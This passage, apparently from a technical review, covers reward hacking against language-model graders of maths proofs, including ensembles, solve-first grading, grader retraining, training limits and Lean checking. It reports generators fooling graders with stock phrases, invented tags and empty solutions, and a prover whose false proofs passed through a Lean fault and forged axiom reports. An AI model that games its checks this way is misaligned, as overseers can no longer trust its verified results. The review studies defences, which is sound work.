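The false-positive rate can't exceed the grader's error rate on the problems the generator got wrong. If the attempt doesn't influence the grader's answer, this is the error rate the grader would have if it solved those problems alone. Zhou's grader solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is about 7%. The observed rate was lower because a grader that makes a mistake usually reaches a different wrong answer from the generator's.

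Zhou concludes from the 71.9% rate, which is far above this limit, that seeing the attempt influenced the grader. This is plausible, but the successful method changed more than the order of the steps. It also replaced the grader's judgement with an exact comparison of answers, and the grader had more room to reason in the experiments where it solved the problem without seeing the attempt. The improvement may therefore not come only from committing to an answer first.

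The method also prevented reward hacking when used as a training reward. Over two rounds, the grader accepted none of the about 380 wrong answers checked, but the generator's accuracy stayed flat.

The protection disappears when the grader can't solve the problem. If it solves only 20% of a set, the limit on its false-positive rate is 80%, and it will reject most correct answers. On programming problems, Zhou made the grader commit to a solution before judging each program, and measured how far its acceptance rate for programs selected by best-of-16 exceeded their true success rate. Solving first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a grader with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion. The protection would also be weaker if the generator and grader made the same mistakes, because their wrong answers would match more often.

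The main difficulty with proofs is that there may be no final answer to compare. Even when there is one, a faulty proof can match it, as the Russian olympiad proof did. Having graders answer the problem first could also encourage the error Sun and colleagues observed, where graders approved damaged reasoning because its answer matched their own.

A grader could write its own proof first and compare the two proofs, but two correct proofs may have almost nothing in common. The grader would need to judge whether the differences matter, which brings back the original problem. If e is the chance that its own proof is wrong, and h the chance that it accepts a wrong proof when its own is right, then

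$$\text{false-positive rate}\ \le\ e+(1-e)\,h$$

For final answers, h is zero because a wrong answer can't match a right one, but for proofs it can be large. Ma and colleagues tested graders with a correct reference solution, which makes e effectively zero. With the reference alone, o3 still over-marked by 0.48 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 2.45. A grader's own proof would probably be no more useful to it than a correct one supplied by a person.

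Zhou suggests that a grader could instead commit to a rubric before reading the attempt, but does not test this. The idea is promising because marking schemes helped more than reference solutions in both sets of proof-grading experiments. But the models in those experiments wrote their schemes from correct solutions. Without a correct solution, a grader would have to identify the steps a proof needs for problems it may be unable to solve.

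## Tests of several graders combined

Combining several grades is a common defence against grading mistakes, but "ensemble" can refer to two methods. Running the same grader several times on each proof reduces the random variation between runs, but it can't remove a mistake that the grader makes every time. Combining different graders can also remove consistent mistakes, provided that the graders don't all make them.

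### Repeating one grader

ProofGrader uses the first method, taking the median of five grades from o3. Ma and colleagues compared several ways of combining the five grades on their 435 expert-marked proofs. Kendall's tau again measures how well a grader ranks proofs of the same problem.

| Method | Mean error (points) | Within one point of the experts | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, on average | 0.98 | 75.5% | 0.51 |
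| Mean of five runs | 0.94 | 69.7% | 0.58 |
| Median of five runs | 0.93 | 77.7% | 0.54 |

The median is slightly better at giving the right mark, but the mean is better at ranking, which matters more for best-of-n and GRPO. Neither is much better than a single run.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the error in each grade has a part that is the same in every run, with average square B, and a random part with variance V. The average of k runs then has an expected squared error of

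$$B + \frac{V}{k}$$

The root-mean-square error was 1.265 for a single run and 1.169 for the mean of five. Solving for the two parts gives a B of about 1.31 and a V of about 0.29, so roughly 80% of the squared error was common to all runs. Even unlimited repetition would only reduce the root-mean-square error to about 1.14. (This is a rough estimate, because the published figures are averages over problems.)

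Making o3 work in stages didn't help either. When it first listed a proof's errors and then graded the proof in a second pass, its mean grading error rose from 0.96 to 1.07. The weaker o4-mini did improve, with its error falling from 1.37 to 1.25.

### Rejecting a proof after one objection

Pessimistic aggregation takes the lowest grade instead of the average, as MiniMax did with M3's three graders. It gives more weight to unfavourable grades because a grader that rejects a proof can point to the error, while one that accepts it may have missed an error. If the grades are only "accept" or "reject", a proof passes only when every check accepts it.

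Suppose a grader detects a subtle error in 30% of its readings. If it reads the proof 11 times independently, a majority vote will reject the proof only 8% of the time, but at least one reading will find the error 98% of the time. Rejecting a proof after any single negative reading also increases false alarms. If each reading wrongly rejects a correct proof 2% of the time, the proof has only an 80% chance of passing all 11.

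Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested this on full proofs. Majority voting made almost no difference however many readings they used, while rejecting a proof after a single objection kept improving the results as they added readings. They also developed a "progressive" version that uses less computation. The grader first reads the whole proof, then checks each half separately, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. It is given the full proof at every stage but looks for errors only in the part it is checking.

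The table gives results on 300 olympiad proofs marked by experts, with a proof counted as correct only if it got full marks. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected.

| Grader | Method | Balanced score | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One reading | 0.78 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 readings, one objection rejects | 0.87 | $0.071 |
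| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.85 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B | One reading | 0.52 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 readings, one objection rejects | 0.77 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.79 | $0.005 |

On the full set of 1,000 proofs, the progressive method reduced GPT-5-mini's false-positive rate from about 34% to 18%. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

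Some of that fall may not be real. The researchers read 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but the experts had given full marks. In 10 of them, the grader had found a critical error that the experts had missed. Six others had minor errors, and only four objections were baseless. For Qwen3-30B, however, 18 of 20 objections were baseless, so pessimism is much riskier with a weak grader.

This review covered only cases where the grader was stricter than the experts. If the experts missed errors in those proofs, they probably also missed some in proofs the grader accepted. Correcting the labels on the accepted proofs would raise the grader's false-positive rate.

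Huang, Tang and colleagues also used the method to help Gemini 3 Pro revise its proofs for the 2025 IMO. The model scored 13 out of 42 without checking, 17 with 12 readings per proof, and 22 with progressive checking. The test covered only six problems, and on one of them the score fell from 6 to 4 under both methods.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to undergraduate and doctoral-exam proofs. They trained a 35-billion-parameter grader on about 2,000 expert annotations, plus repaired proofs that other models had checked. The grader checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. On 94 proofs not used in training, this reduced the false-positive rate from 23% to 15%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

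If the mistakes in the eight readings had been independent, the rule would have cut the false-positive rate to less than one in 100,000 and the acceptance rate for correct proofs to 19%. Both rates fell far less than that, so most of the mistakes must have recurred across readings of the same proof, as they did across ProofGrader's five runs.

The remaining false positives would still matter a great deal on hard problems. If 2% of a generator's proofs are correct, requiring eight acceptances would raise the grader's precision from about 7% to 10% at these error rates, so roughly nine in ten accepted proofs would still be wrong.

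### When different graders share a blind spot

Using different graders should help more, but how much depends on whether they accept the same wrong proofs. Suppose three graders each accept 10% of wrong proofs. If their errors are independent, all three accept only 0.1%. Now suppose instead that 5% of wrong proofs lie in a blind spot that all three share. To reach 10% overall, each grader must also accept about 5.3% of the other wrong proofs. If s is the share of wrong proofs in the shared blind spot, and r is the rate at which each grader independently accepts the others, the share that all three accept is

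$$s + (1-s)\,r^3$$

| Wrong proofs in the shared blind spot | Accepted by one grader | Accepted by all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 60%, after training | 62% | 60% |

Before training, requiring all the graders to agree halves the false-positive rate. If training moves 60% of wrong proofs into the graders' shared blind spot, the panel is hardly better than a single grader. It still helps because it gives almost no reward for errors that only one grader misses, so the generator has fewer blind spots to exploit, but training will favour the ones that remain.

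Graders from different companies can share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judged which of two responses was better, mostly outside mathematics. If the errors of n graders have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as this many independent graders:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

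The main panel used five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the graders' errors was 0.21, so the ten graders were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

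Frontier and open-weight models shared few errors, with a correlation of only 0.07, but adding weaker graders for diversity didn't guarantee better verdicts. A mixed panel of 11 graders reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The mixed panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, but that figure describes how much the average error varies, so it can't be used to predict how often all the graders will accept the same wrong proof.

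There is less direct evidence for proofs. Kong and colleagues classified the wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 and the untrained version of their own grader had accepted. Faulty reasoning and incomplete structure accounted for 88% of GPT-5.5's mistakes and 84% of the untrained grader's. The researchers see this as a shared weakness, but two graders can miss the same kinds of error in different proofs. The percentages may also be similar because these errors are common in wrong proofs. The two IMO proofs that both NVIDIA's graders and an outside panel overrated are more direct evidence of a shared blind spot.

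### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

Two earlier studies, both outside mathematics, reached different conclusions about whether combining graders prevents over-optimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 experiments on instruction-following with five reward models instead of one. The five models shared training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers made 25% of the training labels wrong.

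One study compared three ways of combining scores from five models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, selecting by the lowest score or the penalised average caused no over-optimisation. Selecting by the plain average did when labels were noisy, since one badly mistaken model can raise the average.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original generator. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

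Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained reward models on human preferences for summaries and chatbot answers, and compared two kinds of ensemble. Models in the first kind shared a pretraining run and differed only in later training, while each model in the second had its own pretraining run. When the largest of these models selected summaries, another reward model scored the selected summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for the first kind of ensemble and 90% for the second.

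Even in the more varied ensembles, the models shared weaknesses. When the researchers trained a chatbot against one ensemble, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded general quality, but became short and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. In each case all five models gave higher scores to the changed outputs, so disagreement between them could not reveal the problem.

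The conclusions probably differ because the graders' errors differ in kind. Random seeds and randomly wrong labels produce errors that vary between models, and combining scores can remove those. Human preference data and similar pretraining can give every model the same bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of independently drawn reward models grows, training against their average approaches training against the mean reward of the whole population. If that mean is biased, adding more models makes training follow the bias more closely.

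### A panel of three model families

Zhou tested a panel on wrong answers produced by training. The answers came from the Qwen3-4B generator that had trained on its own verdicts on GSM8K problems. The panel added Llama and Gemma models to the original Qwen grader, and accepted an answer only if all three did. None of them saw the answer key. These are the results of one run on the full test set:

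| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |

The run shown was the best of three for the panel, which accepted an average of 65% of the trained model's wrong answers across the three runs. In the run shown, the panel did hardly better than Llama alone and accepted only 64% of correct answers, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was right.

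The graders tended to accept the same wrong answers even before training. If their errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 24% of wrong answers at that point, not 44%. This suggests a developer could discover much of the problem before training by comparing the panel's false-positive rate with the product of its members' rates.

Training directly against the panel didn't help. On 128 test questions, the share of wrong answers that all three graders accepted rose from 41% to 73%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed the same. The false-positive rate of a larger Qwen model outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%, which suggests that the generator had learned errors that convince graders in general.

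Panels can be more useful when no one has optimised against them. On programming problems, three graders together accepted 16% of an untrained generator's wrong programs, compared with 26% for the strictest grader alone. If the graders' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 7%.

### Whether another voting rule could help

Zhou also proves that, under certain assumptions, no monotone voting rule can solve this problem. A rule is monotone if changing one vote from "reject" to "accept" never causes the panel to reject an attempt it would otherwise have accepted. Majority voting and unanimity are both monotone.

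The main assumption is that a single quantity s, the plausibility of a wrong attempt, drives every grader's verdict. Grader i accepts with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises, and the verdicts are independent once s is fixed. The argument then has four steps:

1. For each grader, draw a random number Uᵢ between 0 and 1, and let the grader accept when Uᵢ ≤ qᵢ(s). This gives the right probability of acceptance.
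2. Keep these random numbers fixed and increase s. Since no qᵢ(s) can fall, votes can change only from "reject" to "accept".
3. Because the rule is monotone, the panel's decision can also change only from "reject" to "accept". Averaged over the random numbers, the panel's probability of acceptance, h(s), therefore never falls as s rises.
4. If every grader accepts, so does the panel. Therefore

$$h(s) \ge q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\cdots q_N(s)$$

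If each grader becomes almost certain to accept, the product approaches 1, and so does the panel's probability of acceptance. Under any monotone rule, training that makes wrong attempts more plausible cannot lower the panel's false-positive rate and will usually raise it.

Under the theorem, some voting rules can still reject more wrong proofs than others. If three graders each independently accept a wrong proof 90% of the time, a majority vote accepts it 97% of the time, while a rule requiring unanimity accepts it 73% of the time. With 20 such graders, the unanimity rule would accept it only 12% of the time. The theorem guarantees failure only when every grader is nearly certain to accept the wrong proof.

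Graders that search for specific errors may also violate the main assumption. Suppose one wrong proof has a stock phrase in place of a missing step, while another includes the step but contains a calculation error. A grader that checks calculations is more likely to accept the first proof, and a grader that looks for gaps is more likely to accept the second. No single measure of plausibility ranks the two proofs correctly for both graders, and requiring both graders to accept a proof could catch both errors. The grader that must commit to its own answer first also falls outside the model, because its verdict depends on whether two answers match.

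However, the inequality in step 4 holds for any individual proof if the graders' verdicts on it are independent, regardless of plausibility. If the generator finds an error that none of the specialised graders checks for, they will all accept the proof, and so will the panel. Specialised graders can therefore shrink the shared blind spot, but no monotone voting rule can remove the rest.

The progressive method gives some evidence that narrow searches help, since for Qwen3-30B it did slightly better than 12 full readings at less than a third of the cost. But it used one model throughout, and for GPT-5-mini the 12 full readings did slightly better. Checking a proof in pieces may also work poorly for gaps in the overall argument, which Kong and colleagues' graders often missed. M3's panel is the closest test of this idea in training, but MiniMax did not separately measure the effect of its error-searching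 grader.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Disagreement between graders can't reveal a mistake they all make. Eisenstein and colleagues suggested that future methods should instead measure how far an output is from the reward model's training data. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) developed such a method for best-of-n, using only one reward model.

They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses from the generator. The network should predict familiar responses well and unusual ones badly, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. If T is the reward model's representation of a response, P the network's prediction and r the original score, the adjusted score is

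$$r - \lambda\,\lVert P - T\rVert^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system then picks the response with the highest adjusted score. The penalty adds roughly as much computation as the reward model itself, and the network needs no correct answers for its training.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on final answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator. On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. These are the accuracies at n = 512 on all three sets of problems, the last of which consists of reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics:

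| Method of selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduced over-optimisation, even though the researchers had trained the network only on GSM8K. But choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. Most of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding strange responses rather than from using the reward model better. Some may also come from formatting. The prompt specified a format for the final number, and in the researchers' examples the penalty favoured a response that followed this instruction over one that did not.

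The method needs access to the grader's internal representations, which rules out most commercial models. It is also untested on proofs, where unfamiliarity could be a poor sign of error. The penalty would barely affect a stock phrase that hides a missing step, because such phrases are common in mathematical writing. A correct proof that takes an unusual route could therefore score lower than a conventional proof with a gap.

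## Retraining the grader, limiting optimisation and checking proofs formally

Marking schemes and panels make a grader harder to fool, but a fixed grader keeps its remaining blind spots throughout a training run. Developers can retrain the grader on the generator's latest proofs, which no audit before training could have included. They can also stop the generator from changing enough to reach the blind spots, or have it write proofs in a formal language that a program can check.

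### How DeepSeek retrained its grader

For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained a grader and a generator in alternation. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them 0, 0.5 or 1. They then used GRPO to train the grader to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score. If s is that score and s′ the prediction, the reward for a correctly formatted report is

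$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Under this reward, a grader that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it has invented the faults it lists. The mathematicians therefore also scored a sample of the grader's reports. Shao and colleagues trained a second grader on those scores to check whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score, then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score for the report, R_meta. Kong and colleagues also used a second grader's score to train their grader.

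The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's accuracy at predicting scores stayed the same. However, the second grader supplied both the reward and the quality scores, so the rise is weak evidence that the reports became more truthful.

The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of it, in the same form as the grader's reports. If the grader gives the proof s and the generator predicted s′, the generator's reward is

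$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

A rejected proof that the generator claimed was perfect receives a reward of 0. If the generator accurately reports the faults, the same proof receives 0.24. An accepted proof with a matching assessment receives 1. When the grader gives only 0 or 1 and R_meta is 1, claiming full marks gives the higher expected reward only if the proof is more likely than not to be accepted.

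But s is the grader's score, not the gold standard. If the grader accepts a proof with a serious gap, a generator that claims full marks can earn 1, while one that admits the gap and gives itself 0 earns only 0.76. The reward for honesty therefore penalises it when the grader misses an error.

Rewarding a model for grading its own work can also encourage it to write work that is easy to grade. *V1*, a 2026 paper on training one model to write and grade programs, describes a loop in which the generator produces empty solutions because the grader can easily reject them. Under DeepSeek's formula, an empty proof that the generator correctly scores 0 could earn 0.24, more than a serious attempt that it wrongly scores as correct. Shao and colleagues do not report this behaviour.

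As the generator improves, its errors become harder to spot, so the grader needs new examples. Shao and colleagues label new proofs as follows:

1. The grader writes n independent reports on each proof.
2. The second grader checks each report that lists faults m times, and a majority vote decides whether the report is valid.
3. If at least k of the reports giving the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
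4. If no report identifies a valid fault, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. The system discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

They then retrain the grader on these labels and continue training the generator. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figure.

This procedure can teach the grader to catch reliably what it previously caught only occasionally. Suppose each report has a 5% chance of exposing a gap, independently of the others. There is then a 4% chance that none of 64 reports exposes it. If each report's chance were 0.1%, that figure would rise to 94%. When no report exposes the gap, the system labels the flawed proof correct and trains the grader to accept it, so retraining could reinforce the grader's failure to catch the gaps it most often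 misses.

The generator also starts each round as a copy of the newly trained grader, so the two are likely to make the same mistakes. MiniMax reduces this risk by using outside models as graders.

### Whether retraining prevented reward hacking

The best evidence comes from mathematicians who marked the finished model's contest proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

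These results came from an extensive search in which the model graded its own proofs. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, then up to 512 revisions per round for up to 16 rounds, which could total more than 8,000 proofs. It stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Every fully solved problem had such a proof, and on the others the model typically identified real faults in its work.

That is encouraging, because a search of this size should often find a blind spot if one is common. But the search can stop early on problems the model solves, and the model fully solved all but four of the 24. During training, a generator could also exploit a blind spot that rarely matters in these contests.

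Shao and colleagues did not train the same generator against a fixed grader for comparison. Their results therefore show that a system with a retrained grader can write correct proofs, but not that retraining was the reason. They also report improvements on 91 other problems and through repeated revision, but their own grader assigned those scores, so reward hacking could also have raised them.

### Training graders on varied proofs

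A grader may generalise better if it learns from many kinds of mistake before training starts. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 20,904 examples, each with a problem, a proof and a verdict. They varied the source of the problems, the models that wrote the proofs and the writing method. Some models wrote proofs from scratch, while others rephrased correct proofs or filled in key steps that the researchers had removed. The last method produced subtle omissions that resemble human mistakes.

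Three language models gave five verdicts between them on each model-written proof, and Yang and colleagues kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. People then checked samples from each combination of source, model and method, and the researchers discarded combinations with too many errors. In the remaining combinations, people agreed with the models 94.3% of the time. This took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand.

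The resulting graders were more accurate on 238 proofs that people had labelled:

| Grader size | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 79.0% |
| 32 billion | 72.5% | 82.4% |

Removing the variety in writing methods lowered the smallest grader's accuracy to 69.9%, below its starting level. Using fewer problem sources lowered it to 72.9%, and using fewer models to 74.1%. Each test also removed more than half of the data, so the smaller training set may explain part of the drop. It cannot explain all of it, because the test with fewer models kept less data than the test with fewer sources but lost less accuracy.

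Training a generator against these graders would still be risky. Judging from the breakdown by type of error, the smallest one accepted about 43% of wrong proofs, down from 56%. The unanimity rule may also preserve mistakes that the three models share, because a flawed proof that all three accept becomes an example of a correct proof. Yang and colleagues found that their smallest grader was better than its original version at best-of-n selection, but they did not use it to train a generator.

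Training the graders was vulnerable to reward hacking too. A grader that guesses a yes-or-no verdict is right about half the time, so training can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to end in the right verdict. With GRPO's usual weighting of tokens, the graders' reasoning became very short or nearly empty, and with another common weighting it became extremely wordy. Yang and colleagues combined the two weightings and added a language model that withheld rewards from garbled or repetitive reasoning. Training then remained stable for more than 300 steps.

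### Limiting how far the generator moves

The usual penalty for drifting from the original generator is a KL penalty, with which training maximises the average grader score minus β times the KL divergence. If the original generator writes a response y with probability π₀(y) and the grader gives it r(y), the ideal result of this training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Two responses with the same score therefore keep their original ratio. A faulty proof that merely ties with a correct one cannot crowd it out, but one with a higher score can when β is small. Take the earlier example in which 10% of proofs are good and score 6, 89% are bad and score 2, and 1% hit a blind spot and score 7:

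| Penalty strength (β) | Share of good proofs | Average grader score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 23% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 42% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 6.8 |

A strong penalty prevents most of the improvement, while a weak one allows proofs that exploit the grader's blind spot to dominate. The best setting, a β of about 0.85, gives 71% good proofs. Finding it requires a gold standard, because the grader score keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

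Early stopping, which ends the run near the point where correctness peaks, has the same difficulty. It also prevents whatever learning would have come later in the run. Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping in every run of their chatbot experiments. With early stopping alone, the smallest model's final win rate was 12.8%, the same as before training. Adding a KL penalty raised it to 16.9%.

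Ackermann and colleagues proposed a different limit, called gradient regularisation. They argue that reward hacking often leads to sharp peaks in the grader score, where a small change to a response causes a large drop. If true quality varies more smoothly, the grader must be wrong about some responses near such a peak. The method therefore favours flatter regions by maximising

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

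where φ stands for the generator's parameters, J is its average grader score and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The generator can move a long way from its starting point if it avoids steep regions. In one set-up, the method lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

They tested both limits on GSM8K final answers, in the experiment mentioned earlier where a 1.5-billion-parameter grader accepted nonsense despite having the correct answers. With no limit, the 0.5-billion-parameter generator fooled it with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The grader score soared, while test accuracy peaked early and then fell. For comparison, the researchers also trained with a program that checked the answer and its format. These are the final accuracies:

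| Limit on training | 0.5B, answer check | 0.5B, model grader | 1.5B, answer check | 1.5B, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty kept the larger generator from collapsing but helped the smaller one much less. It also lowered the smaller generator's score by 8 points when the reward was sound, because the penalty applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones. Gradient regularisation did better in every column. It helped even with the answer check, so some of its advantage probably comes from more stable training rather than from preventing reward hacking.

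The results may not carry over to proofs. Changing one sign can make a correct proof wrong, so true quality can change as sharply as a mistaken score. A grader's blind spot can also be broad. If the grader accepts "it can be shown" and dozens of similar phrases in place of a missing step, small changes of wording will not lower the score, and gradient regularisation has little to penalise. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect regions, though they did not observe this. They also found that the gradient grew as reward hacking began. Tracking the gradient could therefore help detect reward hacking without an answer key, but it might miss a flat blind spot.

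### Lean as the grader

Persuasive writing does not affect a formal checker's verdict. Lean's kernel, a small trusted component, must check every proof. If the kernel works correctly and an accepted proof uses only the standard axioms, the formal statement follows from those axioms. The false-positive rate for that statement is then zero, so an accepted proof is correct even on problems the generator almost never solves.

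Lean can also show where a failed proof went wrong. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter generators with a reward for the whole proof and separate rewards for its steps. In a failed proof, the steps before the first error received one value and all later steps another. This gave the generator more precise feedback than basic GRPO. The gains were modest. One generator's success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark rose from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem, while its rate on ProofNet stayed at about 19%.

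Even when Lean checks the proof, the rest of the reward needs careful design. The 2026 paper *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* gives a bonus when one proof establishes several distinct answers. The method had to stop the generator from earning the bonus by listing 2 and 2.00 as different answers. Lean's check would not have prevented this, because the proof would have been valid.

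### When Lean checks the wrong statement

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. For example, its subtraction on natural numbers returns 0 when the result would otherwise be negative. If a translation includes the condition a − b < 0 for natural numbers a and b, the condition never holds, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. Lean will accept a proof, but the proof may have nothing to do with the original problem.

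*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often automatic translation changes a statement's meaning. With the paper's own translation agent, 87.2% of statements compiled, but only 57.7% passed a check that their meaning was preserved. Human labels confirmed that translation errors caused most of this gap. Newer models did much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 translations by two models released after it, but a review attributed only four of the rejections to translation errors, which suggests that the judge was now less reliable than the translators.

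According to *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), automatic checks that try to prove a translation equivalent to a trusted one reject some correct translations, while checks that test whether later theorems still compile accept some wrong ones. In long texts, the meaning of a term can also depend on earlier definitions and assumptions. Feng, Mao and colleagues built a benchmark of 460 statements with that context and found that recovering such meanings is still difficult (*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, 2026).

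Translating ordinary-language proofs into Lean, as well as problems, can also lead to wrong rewards. If the translator fills a gap in a proof, Lean may accept a proof that the generator did not write. If the translator cannot translate a valid argument, the generator misses a reward it deserved. Developers can avoid these errors by having the generator write in Lean and by fixing the formal statement before training. Experts can then examine the statement once, and the generator cannot replace it with an easier one.

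### Why a proof that compiles may still be false

A reward system can also misread Lean's output. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, published in August 2026, found false proofs that had compiled and passed a text search for "sorry". The proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which attempted 659 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of formal Putnam problems. Because of a fault outside the kernel, some proofs depended on sorryAx, the axiom behind "sorry", without containing the word itself. The axiom can prove anything, so a proof that depends on it establishes nothing.

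The researchers used Lean to list the axioms each compiled proof depended on and removed every proof that used sorryAx. They did this for both ordinary sampling and a tree search guided by compilation results.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Ordinary sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
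| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With ordinary sampling, raising the number of attempts from 32 to 128 seemed to solve five more problems, but the audit reduced that gain to one. The audit also reversed the ranking of the two models. With the same search, DeepSeek had 44 apparent solutions and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B had 36, but the audit left DeepSeek with 25 and removed none of Goedel's.

The counts come from single runs, and the researchers do not claim that tree search caused the false proofs. No other combination of model and benchmark in their experiments produced a false proof that the checking system accepted. Still, the result is close to over-optimisation in the formal setting, since runs with more search found more of these proofs.

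An audit can accept an invalid proof if it relies on text that the submission controls. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes an audit that accepted a proof of a false statement because it read axiom reports from a log, where a submission could forge them. The researchers replaced it with a program that queries the dependencies directly.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends using the strictest available checks in training rewards as well as in final tests. Otherwise, the generator can learn to exploit a fault long before anyone audits the results. One suitable tool is Comparator, which *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses to judge proofs of open problems. Comparator keeps its own trusted copy of the statement, compiles the submission in isolation, and checks that the submission proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. It then rechecks the whole proof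 with the kernel. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses a similar tool, SafeVerify, and explains that rechecking the proof alone is insufficient because a submission can be valid without proving the target statement.

### Faults in the kernel

These tools still rely on the kernel, and researchers found several faults in it during 2026. The release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe one that could make the kernel accept any theorem, even when developers used Comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have this fault, but a specially built proof could exploit it and a different fault in nanoda at the same time. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more ways to produce a false proof, which an OpenAI researcher reported using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted the false proof from one of them. The developers fixed all of these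 faults.

Ordinary mistakes in a proof would not trigger those three faults, because each needs a deliberately constructed input. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. The PutnamBench results are a partial exception, because DeepSeek's model produced proofs that exploited a fault without being asked to. The model may not have intended to cheat, since training can reinforce a faulty pattern without any such intent.

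Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Its first major test came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, far more than any referee could read.

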